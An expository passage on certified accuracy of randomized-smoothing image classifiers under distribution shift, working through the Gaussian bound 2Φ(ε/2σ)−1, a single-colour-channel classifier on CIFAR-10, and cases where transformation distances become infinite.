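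The classifier adds random noise to each image once and labels the result. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the average L2 change is at most ε, accuracy can fall by at most

2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 1, an average change of 0.5 can cost up to 20 percentage points. If an attacker moved every image by 13.3, the formula would permit a loss of practically 100 points, so the guarantee would be empty. If the attacker did this to one image in a hundred, the average change would be 0.133 and the permitted loss about 5 points. That is a valid guarantee for the population, but it gives no indication of which image has the wrong label. It is also weaker than the obvious limit of one point for someone who already knows that only 1% of the images have changed.

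Kumar and colleagues also measure distance by the parameters of a transformation, such as a shift in colour balance. One version of their classifier receives only one colour channel, chosen at random. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.1% however strong the colour shift is, presumably because rescaling the channel to a fixed maximum cancels any factor the shift multiplied it by. A classifier can be unaffected by a large change if it never receives the property that changes. For smooth changes of brightness, this would mean discarding the smooth part of every image, including any information in it that helps identify the object.

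If no setting of the parameters turns one image into the other, the distance between them is infinite. An attacker who applies free-form changes to even a small share of the images can therefore make the average distance infinite, and the certificate then gives no protection. The distance is also infinite if the true label changes, so the theorem assumes that the altered images still show what they showed before. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed formulas of this kind may not suit perceptual changes, and they leave adapting their certificates to harder cases for future research.
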